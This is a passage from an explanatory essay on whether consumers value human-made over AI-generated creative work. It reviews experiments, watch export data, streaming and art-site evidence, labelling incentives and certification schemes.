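Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) They marked it down most for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups' offers of money differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and their offers of work by 0.04 minutes. Both groups also spent about the same time reading. Readers who knew about the AI were somewhat less likely to remember who had said a particular line, which may mean that they read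 less carefully.

Later, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for a human's story, half the share in *Struggle Premium*. The difference may be because Abel and Johnson's readers had just named a price and could say it would have stayed the same, as 61.9% did. The 36.6% mainly explained that human writing is more meaningful and that they cared about writers' livelihoods. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about as much money and work to finish reading it.

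Readers' lower ratings of stories labeled as AI-written may be consistent with what they offered to pay. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, so if that effect carried over to money at the same rate, it should have lowered offers by about 1.3 cents. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out so small a drop. Many readers may mildly dislike AI stories, by about a penny's worth, rather than state a preference for human writing that they don't act on.

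A large premium is much harder to reconcile with these results. The average offer was about 18 cents, so a 62% discount would have been 11 cents, a difference Abel and Johnson could easily have detected.

Some features of their design might hide a preference. Readers were already halfway through the story, and someone who would never start an AI story might still pay to find out how one ends. Abel and Johnson point out that people also decided in private, so they could not signal their values to others. The payments came out of readers' bonuses and did not go to Brown, so readers who cared about writers' livelihoods had no reason to pay extra.

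### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann dealt with some of these problems in October 2026 by creating a market in which designers earned what customers were willing to pay. Their three studies had 1,025 participants in the United States.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game each time. They tested each version before asking for more changes. The same people then tried another participant's game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. What they actually paid depended on a random price.

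An AI designed some of the games on sale. It received the plain game with a request to make it "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play", then wrote a single message to the same coding agent. It could not test or revise the result, so the human designers had an advantage. The second study brought in 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators. In the third, 549 new customers valued a mixture of amateur, professional and AI games.

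Even so, customers in the first study would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In the third study, the AI's games also beat the professionals', and customers rated them as more fun, more creative and more polished. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI may have generated more ideas. Its single message about a game averaged 235 words, while a professional's messages about a game averaged 89 words in total and an amateur's averaged 60.

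The designers did not expect this. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds in the AI's favour as soon as they read its idea, before playing the game. Part of the error was that they overestimated what their own games would sell for. Amateurs expected 52 cents and got 37, while professionals expected 55 and got 35. So creative workers who insist that customers will always prefer the human product may be honestly mistaken about how good the alternative is, rather than protecting their status.

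Conlon and Schwardmann tested for a human-origin premium by comparing results when customers knew who or what had designed each game with results from a blind comparison, in which they didn't know. Because the AI's games were better, a premium would appear only as a smaller lead for the AI when customers knew the designer.

| | AI's lead when blind | AI's lead when disclosed | Left for human origin |
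|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents |
| First and third studies together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents |

The 0.8-cent difference has a p-value of 0.79, meaning that if labels had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 79% of the time. The 4.3-cent difference in the first study is larger, but chance would produce one at least that large about a third of the time.

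A result like this could arise simply because customers ignored the labels, or because the blind customers worked out who had designed each game, so the labels added no information. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for both. Customers correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of games, and the blind customers' guesses were about the same for both kinds of game.

Some customers in the third study learned that the human designer would receive the amount they stated, and others that the amount would make no difference to the designer. This also had no detectable effect on the AI's lead, which is evidence against the idea that people pay more for human work to support the worker, at least when the worker is an anonymous stranger and the sums are tiny.

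The first study also offers weak evidence on whether labels raise the value of human work or lower the value of AI work. Disclosure lowered the average price of human games by 3.4 cents and of AI games by 7.7 cents. These figures suggest that the human label added nothing and the small premium came entirely from a discount on AI games, but the 3.4-cent fall could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and Gosline found a similar order in 2023, although they measured perceived quality instead of price. People rated advertising content by AI above content by professionals, and learning the source reduced the gap without reversing it. In both cases, knowing that a person was involved did not make up for the difference in quality.

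It is less clear how far this result extends. The labels showed only whether a person or an AI gave the instructions, and customers who value handwork may not think that typing three messages counts. People played for about a minute and had nothing to keep or give away. The designers were anonymous and had no reputations. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to mid-level creative jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. They also think that familiarity between makers and customers might create a preference for human work that a label doesn't.

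### Auctions of prints and mugs

An auction for a physical object removes some of these limits, because the winner takes something home. *Valuing AI Art* describes one planned for late 2024 with 240 students at Newcastle University. In its design, students submit sealed bids in groups of four, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the bids for a print are £9, £7, £5 and £4, the highest bidder gets it for £7. As with a random price, a bid determines whether someone wins but not what they pay, so their best bid is what the print is worth to them. The main difference is that other bidders set the price, and the wish to beat them may lead some people to bid more than that.

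The students each had a budget and bid on ten prints, knowing that only one round, chosen at random, would count. This stopped them from saving money for later rounds. Before the bidding, the team explained why bidding honestly was the best strategy and gave each student a practice exercise.

They assigned the students to four groups, which bid on human or AI prints with or without information about the source. This design can measure both the gain from a human label and the AI discount. The team registered three predictions in advance:

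- The AI label would lower bids for AI prints.
- The human label would raise bids for human prints.
- Labelled human prints would attract higher bids than labelled AI prints.

Registering predictions prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing which differences turn out to be large.

Lane, Pickard and Walker titled their 2025 paper on this auction *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, but "indifference" is a strong word for a sample of this size. In planning the next experiment, the team reported that bids in the two labelled groups had a standard deviation of 2.33, presumably in pounds. With that spread and the planned 60 bidders in each group, the auction had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of about £1.20. It would almost certainly have detected a £3 premium but could easily have missed one of 50p.

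The second auction was designed to detect a smaller premium. The 2026 plan for *Valuing AI Art*, which added the haiku mugs, called for 252 people per group, enough to detect a premium of about 58p. Each person had £12 to bid. Despite the first result, the team again predicted lower bids for AI work. They dropped the unlabelled groups, so the auction can measure the whole premium for human work but not how much of it comes from a discount on AI work.

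In July 2026 the team released *A Silver Lining?* (Lane, Pickard and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on preferences for human-made and AI-generated production in "two domains". The title is more hopeful than the first one, but it is a question rather than a finding, so citing it as evidence for a premium would be a mistake.

### Common errors

Besides the contrast effect, another reason to be careful with side-by-side labels is that forced choices exaggerate weak preferences. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) compared a rating experiment with 250 people and a forced-choice experiment with 102. Only the choice experiment clearly showed a preference for human art. The researchers think that ratings are not sensitive enough and that comparisons are closer to how people encounter art in real life. That may be right, but a free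 choice between two pictures shows only which one people prefer, not how much more they would pay for it. Everyone would choose the human picture even if they all thought it was worth only one penny more.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. *Struggle Premium* asked people how important an artist's effort is, whether AI art lacks emotional depth, and whether they would pay more for human work. It is easy to tell which answers sound cultured. Showing each person only one label makes the purpose harder to guess, and real payments make it more expensive to give the expected answer. Neither fully solves the problem, since a reader who sees "written by Artificial Intelligence" in an experiment about creative writing may well suspect that the study is testing the label's effect.

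If human and AI works differ in quality, comparing them can produce a premium for either one. In *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned charcoal drawings, logos and watercolours from people, then had an AI make pictures based on them, so that people could grade and bid on both. The paired pictures have similar subjects, but one may still be better than the other.

Besides matching works on price, the Newcastle team tried to keep only pictures whose source people could not detect. A picture passed if viewers' average estimate of the chance that a person made it was not clearly different from 50%. But an average of 50% can mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the viewers are certain a person made it and the other half are certain an AI did. In the second case, a human label would contradict what half of the buyers believed and only confirm what the others already thought.

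An imprecise null result does not prove that the premium is zero. It means that researchers cannot distinguish the effect from zero, and many other effects may fit the data equally well. The p-value for Conlon and Schwardmann's pooled result implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a 5-cent preference for AI designers to a 7-cent preference for human ones. Since the average human game was worth 37 cents, the true premium could be almost a fifth of the price. In their first study alone, it could be as much as 13 cents, or about a third.

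Abel and Johnson's data are similarly consistent with a premium of 2 or 3 cents on a story ending worth 18 cents. These ranges rule out a 62% discount in either setting. They also show that human origin did not close the gap for the human games, because the AI games kept a clear lead of 6 cents after disclosure. But the ranges are too wide to show whether a human label is worth 5% or nothing to a seller, and 5% could be the whole profit on a mug. Conlon and Schwardmann would need roughly eighteen times as many valuations as they collected to reliably detect a premium that small in the games market.

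## Checking the premium against markets and labels

Market data cover far more purchases than any experiment, and the buyers spend their own money. But shops don't randomly assign labels to identical objects, as researchers can. A handmade mug often also has better clay, a known potter's name on the base and a shorter production run, any of which could explain its higher price.

### Adjusting prices for other differences

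Suppose a shop stocks ten factory-made mugs and ten handmade ones.

| Kind of mug | Factory-made | Handmade |
|---|---|---|
| Earthenware, unknown name | 7 at £8 | 1 at £11 |
| Porcelain, unknown name | 2 at £14 | 2 at £17 |
| Porcelain, well-known name | 1 at £26 | 7 at £29 |

The handmade mugs cost £24.80 on average and the factory mugs £11, a gap of £13.80. But within each row, the gap is only £3. The other £10.80 arises because most of the handmade mugs are porcelain with a well-known name, and most of the factory mugs have neither feature.

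With thousands of products, economists make this adjustment by hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price. For this shop it would give:

price = £8 + £6 if porcelain + £12 if the name is well known + £3 if handmade

The adjusted gap of £3 is a much better estimate of the human-made premium than £13.80, but it can still be wrong because the regression can only adjust for recorded features. If handmade mugs also keep tea warm for longer, and buyers would pay £2 for that, human origin accounts for only £1 of the £3.

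It can also adjust for too much. Buyers may pay extra for the well-known name because its owner is famous for working by hand, in which case part of the £12 is also due to human origin. Similarly, a potter sells few mugs because handwork is slow, so adjusting for scarcity removes whatever buyers pay for exclusivity. That adjustment is right when asking whether people value human work for its own sake, but not when asking how much more a potter can charge.

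The most serious problem is that prices depend on costs as well as preferences. If working by hand adds £3 to the cost of a mug and potters compete with each other, handmade mugs will sell for £3 more whether their buyers value the handwork at £3 or £30. Customers who value it at less than £3 will buy the factory mug. The price gap is therefore the minimum that buyers of handmade mugs would pay for the handwork, and it doesn't measure what the average customer would pay. To learn about other customers, a researcher also needs to know how many mugs of each kind the shop sells.

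### Mechanical watches after quartz

Mechanical watches are a popular example of a worse-performing product that kept a high price. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japanese firms undercut Swiss watchmakers with quartz watches, which keep time with a battery and a vibrating crystal and are cheaper and more accurate. More than half of Swiss watch companies went bankrupt within a decade of quartz's debut, according to Fortune (2015). Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, recounts that people thought mechanical watches were "dead" in 1983, but by 2008 the Swiss mechanical industry led the world in watch exports by value.

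The table below compares Swiss watch exports in 2018 and 2025. The 2018 figures come from the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics (Full Digest)* (2026). The average prices are calculated from the other figures. They are export prices, which are lower than shop prices.

| | Mechanical | Electronic |
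|---|---|---|
| Watches exported, 2018 | 7.5 million | 16.2 million |
| Watches exported, 2025 | 5.2 million | 9.4 million |
| Value, 2018 | CHF 16.3 billion | CHF 3.6 billion |
| Value, 2025 | CHF 20.9 billion | CHF 3.5 billion |
| Average price, 2018 | CHF 2,172 | CHF 222 |
| Average price, 2025 | CHF 4,011 | CHF 373 |

In 2025, mechanical watches made up 36% of Switzerland's watch exports by number and 86% by value. The average mechanical watch cost almost eleven times as much as the average electronic one, despite keeping worse time.

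This is strong evidence that better and cheaper machines don't always destroy demand for what they replace. But the gap of about CHF 3,640 is even less like a human-made premium than the £13.80 gap between the mugs. Mechanical watches are more likely to have gold cases and famous names, and a small number of very expensive watches dominate the averages. Watches with an export price above CHF 3,000 made up 13% of exports by number in 2025 and 80% by value. If all of them were mechanical, the remaining mechanical watches would average about CHF 408, or CHF 35 more than the average electronic watch. The gap among cheaper watches is actually larger, because some expensive watches are quartz. If 100,000 of the expensive watches were quartz, at an average of CHF 10,000 each, the gap among watches priced below CHF 3,000 would be about CHF 420, still a small fraction of CHF 3,640.

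The recent rise in prices also has little to do with how the watches work. Between 2018 and 2025 the average price rose by 85% for mechanical watches and 68% for electronic ones. Something that affects both, such as the price of gold or a decision to stop making the cheapest models, probably explains most of the increase. In *Swiss Watch Industry 2026*, Faurote (2026) reports, citing Deloitte, that Switzerland exported 43% fewer watches in 2025 than in 2016, but their value was 34% higher.

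In 2026 that trend weakened. FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* reports that the number of watches exported rose by 2.3% while their value fell by 0.6%. In October, the latest month available, the number rose by 12.9% from a year earlier, to 1.5 million, and the value by 9.1%, to CHF 2.46 billion, according to La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026). American tariffs had depressed the figures for October 2025, so these increases exaggerate the recovery.

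Mechanical watches with an export price below CHF 500 accounted for most of the increase in watch numbers in the first half of 2026, rising by 23.8%. These watches are too cheap to display much wealth, so at least some people seem to want a mechanical watch for other reasons. They may not want handwork, though, since machines assemble the Sistem51, a mechanical watch that Swatch has sold since 2013, and people help to assemble many quartz watches. Even a perfect adjustment for gold, brand and scarcity would therefore give the price of a mechanical movement rather than the price of human labour.

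A better comparison would be two watches with the same brand, case and movement, one assembled by a watchmaker and the other by a robot. Brand might matter more to buyers than how the watch was assembled. Swissinfo's *High-end boom masks Swiss watch industry polarisation* describes manufacturers that are cutting production and relying on state support to protect jobs while the top of the market booms. If buyers mainly wanted traditional craftsmanship, the recovery would probably be more even.

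### AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, uses software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 of these a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically from people who play their own tracks automatically to collect royalties. At that rate, real listening to these tracks would be less than 0.5% of all streams.

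The low share of streams that AI music gets on Deezer does not show that listeners have rejected it. Deezer leaves tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to this policy.

Comparing uploads with streams would be misleading even without the policy. New tracks compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by unknown humans presumably get few plays too. A fair test would be to recommend new AI songs and new songs by unknown musicians equally often, then compare how many listeners finish each one or play it again. That would still measure attention rather than willingness to pay, since subscribers pay the same fee whatever they play.

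Deezer also commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97% failed to tell two AI songs from one human song in a blind test. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, people who tossed a coin for each would have passed 12.5% of the time. A pass rate of 3% would then mean that the songs misled listeners. Being made by AI therefore probably doesn't make music sound too bad to attract an audience, although two songs chosen for a test may be much better than a typical upload.

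In the same survey, 45% of people who use streaming services said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes this music from search results. The number of people who use the switch will be better evidence of demand than the number who say they want it. But the switch is free, so its use won't show how strongly people feel. Deezer could learn more by charging a small monthly fee.

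### AI pictures on Pixiv

Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, is a more useful case because researchers can compare the site before and after AI arrived. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies the release of the image generator NovelAI in October 2022. By November, AI had generated about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's appearance consistent from one panel to the next.

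Kim and colleagues used the comic artists as a comparison group. They calculated:

effect on illustrators = change in illustrators' uploads − change in comic artists' uploads

Subtracting the change in comic artists' uploads from the change in illustrators' uploads removes the effect of anything that affected the whole site, such as a seasonal lull. The study included only people who had posted before NovelAI's release, very few of whom switched to AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who mostly posted links to commercial sites, where fans could buy books or subscriptions, and 9.4% among the rest.

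Their work also attracted less attention. Pixiv users can bookmark a picture to save it to a personal collection, and illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the release, again relative to comics. Both bookmarks and uploads fell more for franchises that had attracted more AI pictures.

These results count against a strong and universal preference for human art. If all Pixiv users had wanted only human pictures, the labelled AI pictures should not have drawn much attention away from them. But users may have missed human pictures because they had to scroll past so many AI ones. Newcomers who mainly used AI each uploaded about 15 illustrations a month, while established illustrators each uploaded fewer than two. Kim and colleagues suggest that separate pages for human and AI work might reduce this problem. If separating the pages restored most of the lost bookmarks, that would suggest users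 had preferred human pictures all along but had trouble finding them.

Adjusting for age reverses the result of a study that compared bookmarks on AI and human illustrations. Across all the pictures, the AI ones received an average of 51 bookmarks a month and the human ones 29. But many of the human pictures were years old, and pictures get fewer bookmarks as they age. Among pictures no more than three months old, the human ones received 75 a month and the AI ones 63.

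That is 16% fewer bookmarks for AI pictures, but the gap doesn't measure how much people discount a picture because AI made it. The comparison doesn't adjust for how many followers each artist had, and AI pictures may simply have been worse in early 2023, when the data end. Bookmarks are also free, and they matter to artists mainly because some of the people who bookmark a picture later pay for a subscription or commission.

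Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, come closer to measuring spending, because they studied sales on an image marketplace before and after it admitted labelled AI images. Kim and colleagues count this among several papers that report similar declines in human creators' output. Stanford GSB says the sample included more than 3.2 million images and the buyers might be bloggers or businesses that need a picture for a pamphlet. Such buyers have little reason to care who made the picture, since their readers will rarely find out. A small premium for human-made images there would not show that collectors or fans are equally indifferent.

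### Why unverifiable labels attract false claims

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge an important quality even after using it. Human authorship is increasingly such a quality, because AI can imitate the features people used to rely on to recognize it. A watch repairer can open a watch to check whether it is mechanical, but nobody can find out who wrote a haiku by examining it.

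This gives sellers of AI work a reason to lie. Suppose, as before, that customers would pay £9 for a mug with a poet's haiku and £6 for one with an AI's. If they know that only a share, t, of the mugs labelled "human" are genuine, they will pay:

W(human label) = £6 + t × £3

A seller who puts a false label on an AI mug gains t × £3. Suppose a false label costs the seller an average of £1 a mug, given the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. Lying is then profitable as long as t is more than one third. If there are enough unscrupulous sellers, they will keep adding false labels until only a third of the labels are genuine, and the label will then add only £1 to the price.

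In this model, every customer would pay £3 more for a poem that they knew was a poet's. If a false claim costs the liar less than £3, the market premium falls to that cost. If it costs £3 or more, nobody lies and the premium stays at £3. If nobody checks, lying costs nothing and the premium disappears, even though customers value a poet's work as much as before. A small premium in a real market can therefore mean that buyers don't care about human origin or that they don't believe the labels. Laboratory experiments are better at isolating the first explanation, since participants have less reason to distrust a researcher than a shop.

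The model assumes that customers know how common false labels are. In practice they may take years to find out, and the first sellers to lie will make a lot of money in the meantime.

Some independent musicians and record labels now describe their work as "human-first". In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu, the co-founder of a music-technology company, welcomes the trend but argues that the phrase is currently worthless as a signal because anyone can use it. She adds that musicians and labels gain an incentive to lie just when the phrase starts to attract customers.

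Enforcement can take a lot of work even when the product is a physical object. The Swiss watch federation (FH) reports that in 2025 it took part in seizures of 221,961 counterfeit items in 3,672 operations, had more than 1.3 million online listings removed, and trained over 1,700 customs and police officers. Its technical staff also examined 192 watches for evidence. An investigator of literary fraud would have only drafts and notes to examine, and AI can produce those too.

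### What the certification schemes check

The main schemes differ in what they promise and in who stands behind the promise.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored books | A human wrote the text | The author |
| Austrian model contract | Disclosure of AI use | The people who sign the contract |
| "Human-first" music | Whatever the musician means by it | The musician |
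| Certificate of Embodied Production | Recordings made without automatic correction of timing or pitch, or generative AI | The Musical Form Institute |
| Deezer's AI label | Tracks that AI generated in full | Deezer's software |

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, runs the best-known mark for books. The Guild's *Human Authored Certification* explains that authors certify their own books and that the mark means a human wrote the text. The Writers' Union of Canada now offers the mark to its almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). The mark allows AI only as an assistant, for example in research and outlining.

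This rule applies only to the sentences. A novelist could ask an AI system for a plot outline, write every word of the book and use the mark honestly. Readers who buy novels for the prose would have no complaint, but those who value the author's invention might feel cheated. Ruskin cared more about invention than execution, so he would probably have wanted a different rule. Any premium for books with the mark would therefore be for human sentences, and readers who assumed the mark also covered the plot would be paying for something they might not get.

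Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected a general "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. One likely difficulty with a sticker is that its absolute claim is easy to break by accident, since a translator's dictionary or an editor's grammar checker may contain AI without the author's knowledge. A contract can require someone to disclose exactly what they used, and it gives the other party a legal remedy if the disclosure is false. But readers don't see the contract, so it can't affect what they pay unless the publisher passes the information on. Belgian publishers are still considering a no-AI mark.

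Zhu proposes something similar for music. Musicians already have to accept contract terms when they upload songs through a distributor, the company that delivers the songs to streaming services. Distributors could add specific questions about how people used AI in the recording, and a musician who lied would be in breach of contract. Zhu thinks this would cost almost nothing to run.

Jeffrey Anthony, who directs the Musical Form Institute, disagrees. In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), he points out that a distributor who accuses a customer of lying will need evidence, an appeals process and possibly lawyers. A banned musician can also go to another distributor. Anthony has an interest in the matter, since his institute runs a rival scheme, but his argument is sound. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, and that chance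 is close to zero if nobody investigates whether musicians ticked the checkbox truthfully.

Under his own scheme, the Certificate of Embodied Production, the institute evaluates applicants against a published standard. As of August 2026, its registration as a US certification mark was pending. The standard also rules out software that moves notes onto an exact beat or corrects a singer's pitch, on the grounds that this takes control of the performance away from the musicians. This rule makes the certificate's claim more precise but excludes much music that most people would call human-made. If certified recordings sold for more, listeners might be paying for unedited performance rather than human origin.

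Deezer labels AI tracks instead of human ones. Its software looks for the usually inaudible traces that music generators leave in the audio. Deezer, which also sells the software, puts its accuracy at 99.8%. It may miss about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, about 180 would get through. Deezer (2026) also offers a detector for playlists on other major streaming services, so listeners can now partly check for themselves.

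Zhu nevertheless writes that no existing detector can be trusted to establish that a human sang a song. Both could be right about different claims. Deezer's software may be very good at recognising audio from a known generator, so it can catch someone who uploads a generated track as their own performance. But a person's recording of a song that an AI system wrote won't contain the same traces, so this kind of detector can't show who wrote the melody.

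### Paying an artist to remake an AI image

TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes people who generate images, music or designs with AI and then pay professionals to remake them. One company, Art & See, does this for pictures. Some customers are already happy with the AI's version but still want a person to help make it.

This is real spending, and it fits both Veblen's theory and some less cynical explanations. A painting has brushstrokes and a surface that an image on a screen lacks, and it may look better on a wall. The customer may also enjoy working with an artist or want to support one. To find how much of the price comes from the human hand, the company could offer the same image painted by a robot with the same paint and type of canvas.

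TechRadar connects the practice with "human washing", a term for brands that exploit the appeal of human craft, sometimes while hiding their own use of AI. The private customers here are not deceiving anyone, since they know where the design came from. But if one of them later sold the picture as "hand-painted", the true description could still mislead a buyer into believing that the painter had thought of the picture.

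### Looking for a price effect

Makridis argues in *Creative work in the age of generative AI* that credible evidence of a work's origin, such as certification, becomes economically important if audiences value human-made work. Zhu goes further and treats the spread of "human-first" labels as a sign that the market is putting a price on authorship. But the spread of a label among musicians shows only that they expect it to help them. Similarly, the number of Canadian writers who may use the Human Authored mark doesn't measure what readers will pay for it. None of this evidence shows that any of the schemes affects prices.

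Comparing sales of books with and without the mark would not settle the matter either. Authors who apply for it may have more loyal readers, or write in genres where readers care more about AI, and some of the sales attributed to the mark would then have happened anyway. A publisher could avoid this by printing the mark on half the copies of a new novel and sending marked and unmarked copies to shops at random. Both versions would normally have the same price, so the publisher would check whether the marked copies sold faster, or sold just as well at £1 more. If they didn't, the publisher would still need to ask customers whether they had noticed the mark and believed it.

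## Testing whether buyers want status or something else

If the marked copies of that novel outsold the unmarked ones, the publisher would know that some readers care who wrote it, but not why. Some might want other people to see them with a human-written book. Others might feel closer to a human author, or trust one to write a better ending. A researcher can separate these motives by changing something that matters to only one of them and checking whether the human-made premium changes too.

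For display, that something is an audience. Suppose some people buy a haiku mug for a shared office, where colleagues will see whether a poet or an AI wrote the haiku, and others buy one to use alone at home. People may pay more for any mug that colleagues will see, so the researcher has to compare premiums rather than prices:

effect of the audience = premium in the office − premium at home

| | Poet's mug | AI's mug | Premium |
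|---|---|---|---|
| At home | £9 | £6 | £3 |
| In the office, if buyers just want a nicer mug there | £11 | £8 | £3 |
| In the office, if buyers want to display human work | £11 | £7 | £4 |

Only the last row is evidence of display, which accounts for £1 of the £4. The audience doesn't change the mug's quality, the poet's effort or the number of mugs, so none of these can explain the extra £1. A wish to look kind could explain it, because colleagues may think well of someone who supports a poet. That explanation would be less likely if buyers would still pay the extra £1 when colleagues knew that the poet would get none of the money.

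To test for exclusivity, a researcher can use a lottery to bar some people from buying the mug, and vary how many are barred. This works better than making fewer mugs, because buyers may take a small edition as a sign of quality, while a random draw gives them no information about the mug. If the premium grows as more people are barred, neither beliefs about quality nor the poet's effort can explain the growth.

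A third test checks whether people prefer human-made objects both for expressing their identity and for purely practical uses. If they prefer them only for expressing identity, a general dislike of machines or a general belief that people do better work is not enough to explain the preference. This is the weakest of the three tests for status, because someone can use a mug to express their faith or sense of humour without claiming a higher rank.

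### Love, effort and the maker's touch

Some explanations of the premium don't involve status. In *The negative handmade effect*, Song, He and Jiang (2023) credit Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer with showing in 2015 that people favour handmade products mainly because the products seem to contain the maker's love. Fuchs and colleagues ran four studies comparing products described as handmade with products described as machine-made. Love helped to explain the appeal of the handmade products even after the researchers allowed for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride.

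Their strongest evidence concerns gifts. Shoppers were keener on handmade than machine-made gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant recipients. Shoppers would also pay more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they only wanted the product that performed best. A desire to show off taste doesn't predict this very well, because a gift to a colleague can do that at least as well as a gift to a sister.

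Ratings are weaker evidence because someone who likes a bar of soap for looking expensive may agree that it "contains love" simply because they like it. The idea that a product can contain love also appears in research on food. According to *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building* (2026), consumers often think AI-made products lack warmth because they believe only human touch can transfer love, even though they generally expect AI to make food safer.

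Effort is a second explanation. In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge a poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours thought the poem was better and worth more money. Kruger's team called this use of effort as a clue to quality the effort heuristic, and found that people relied on it more when quality was harder to judge.

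Using effort as a clue to quality differs from valuing effort for its own sake. If effort is only a clue, it should stop mattering once buyers can judge the quality directly, for example by cutting bread with two knives. Someone who values the work itself will still prefer the knife that took longer to make.

Veblen would reply that effort impresses people because labour is expensive. A shop could test this by offering two equally good mugs that each took £30 of labour to make. One potter earned £10 an hour and took three hours, while the other earned £30 an hour and took one. Buyers who care about labour cost should have no preference, while those who value effort should choose the slower potter's mug. Veblen's marks of handwork may also matter less when buyers learn about the work directly. *Struggle Premium* cites Yusa and colleagues, who observed that drawing attention to human labour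 in AI-assisted art increased its perceived authenticity more than visible imperfections did.

A third explanation is that buyers value an object's physical contact with its maker. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, asks why people still pay so much for originals when they could download or 3D-print identical copies. They may do so partly because they think an object carries something of whoever touched it. In 2012 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom published five experiments with imaginary originals and duplicates. They concluded that people value original art partly as a unique creative act and partly for its contact with the artist.

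Two years later, Newman and Bloom found similar evidence in real spending. They looked at three estate auctions and asked people to estimate how much the former owner had touched each item. Higher estimates predicted higher bids for the belongings of well-liked people such as John F. Kennedy, and lower bids for those of disliked people such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff. In a follow-up experiment, people said they would pay substantially less for a liked celebrity's sweater if it had been sterilised. A sterilised sweater is just as rare and just as impressive to guests, so exclusivity and display don't explain the drop.

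Contact with the artist can't be the whole explanation, though. Adler compares the art market with the market for non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership. People have paid large sums for these tokens even though the artist never touched them and anyone can view the associated images for free. Buyers may have hoped to resell them at a profit, a motive researchers also need to exclude.

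### When the handmade label backfires

Song and colleagues argue that the maker's presence can also put buyers off. A potter who shaped a bowl by hand may seem to have a lasting claim on it, so the buyer feels less strongly that the bowl is "mine". Usually this doesn't matter much. In one of their pilot studies, perceived love predicted how much people liked handmade products, and the feeling of ownership did not. But people who feel they have lost control of their lives look for things that are fully theirs, and a factory bowl serves that purpose better.

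Song and colleagues tested this in four studies, one of which used real bidding. People preferred handmade products when they felt in control, but preferred ordinary ones when that feeling was threatened. The reversal was weaker when buyers could customise the product, presumably because their own choices made it feel like theirs again.

This result is some evidence against the idea that handmade goods are mainly status symbols. In 2008 Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky found that people who felt powerless would pay more for goods associated with high status, but not for other goods. If a handmade bowl were a status symbol, losing control should make people want it more. The comparison is loose, because someone can lack control over events without feeling inferior to anybody.

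Zhang, Bai and Ma reported in 2022 that people would pay more for AI-designed T-shirts and mugs than for human-designed ones. *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)* (2026) notes that findings on AI-designed products conflict, and suggests that an AI label can make a product seem novel and modern. If novelty explains the result for mugs, the premium may not last, because AI-designed mugs are much less unusual now than they were in 2022.

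### Tattoos, posters and glasses

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni used the identity test in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*. They asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo, with a choice between a tattooist and a robot, or having one removed, with a choice between a doctor and a robot. The students read that both options would give identical results. They rated their preference from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning a stronger preference for the human, and averaged 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one.

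The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the students preferred a human for both jobs. They may have done so because they didn't fully believe the promise of identical results, and a robot's mistake would be more visible in a new tattoo than in the removal of an old one.

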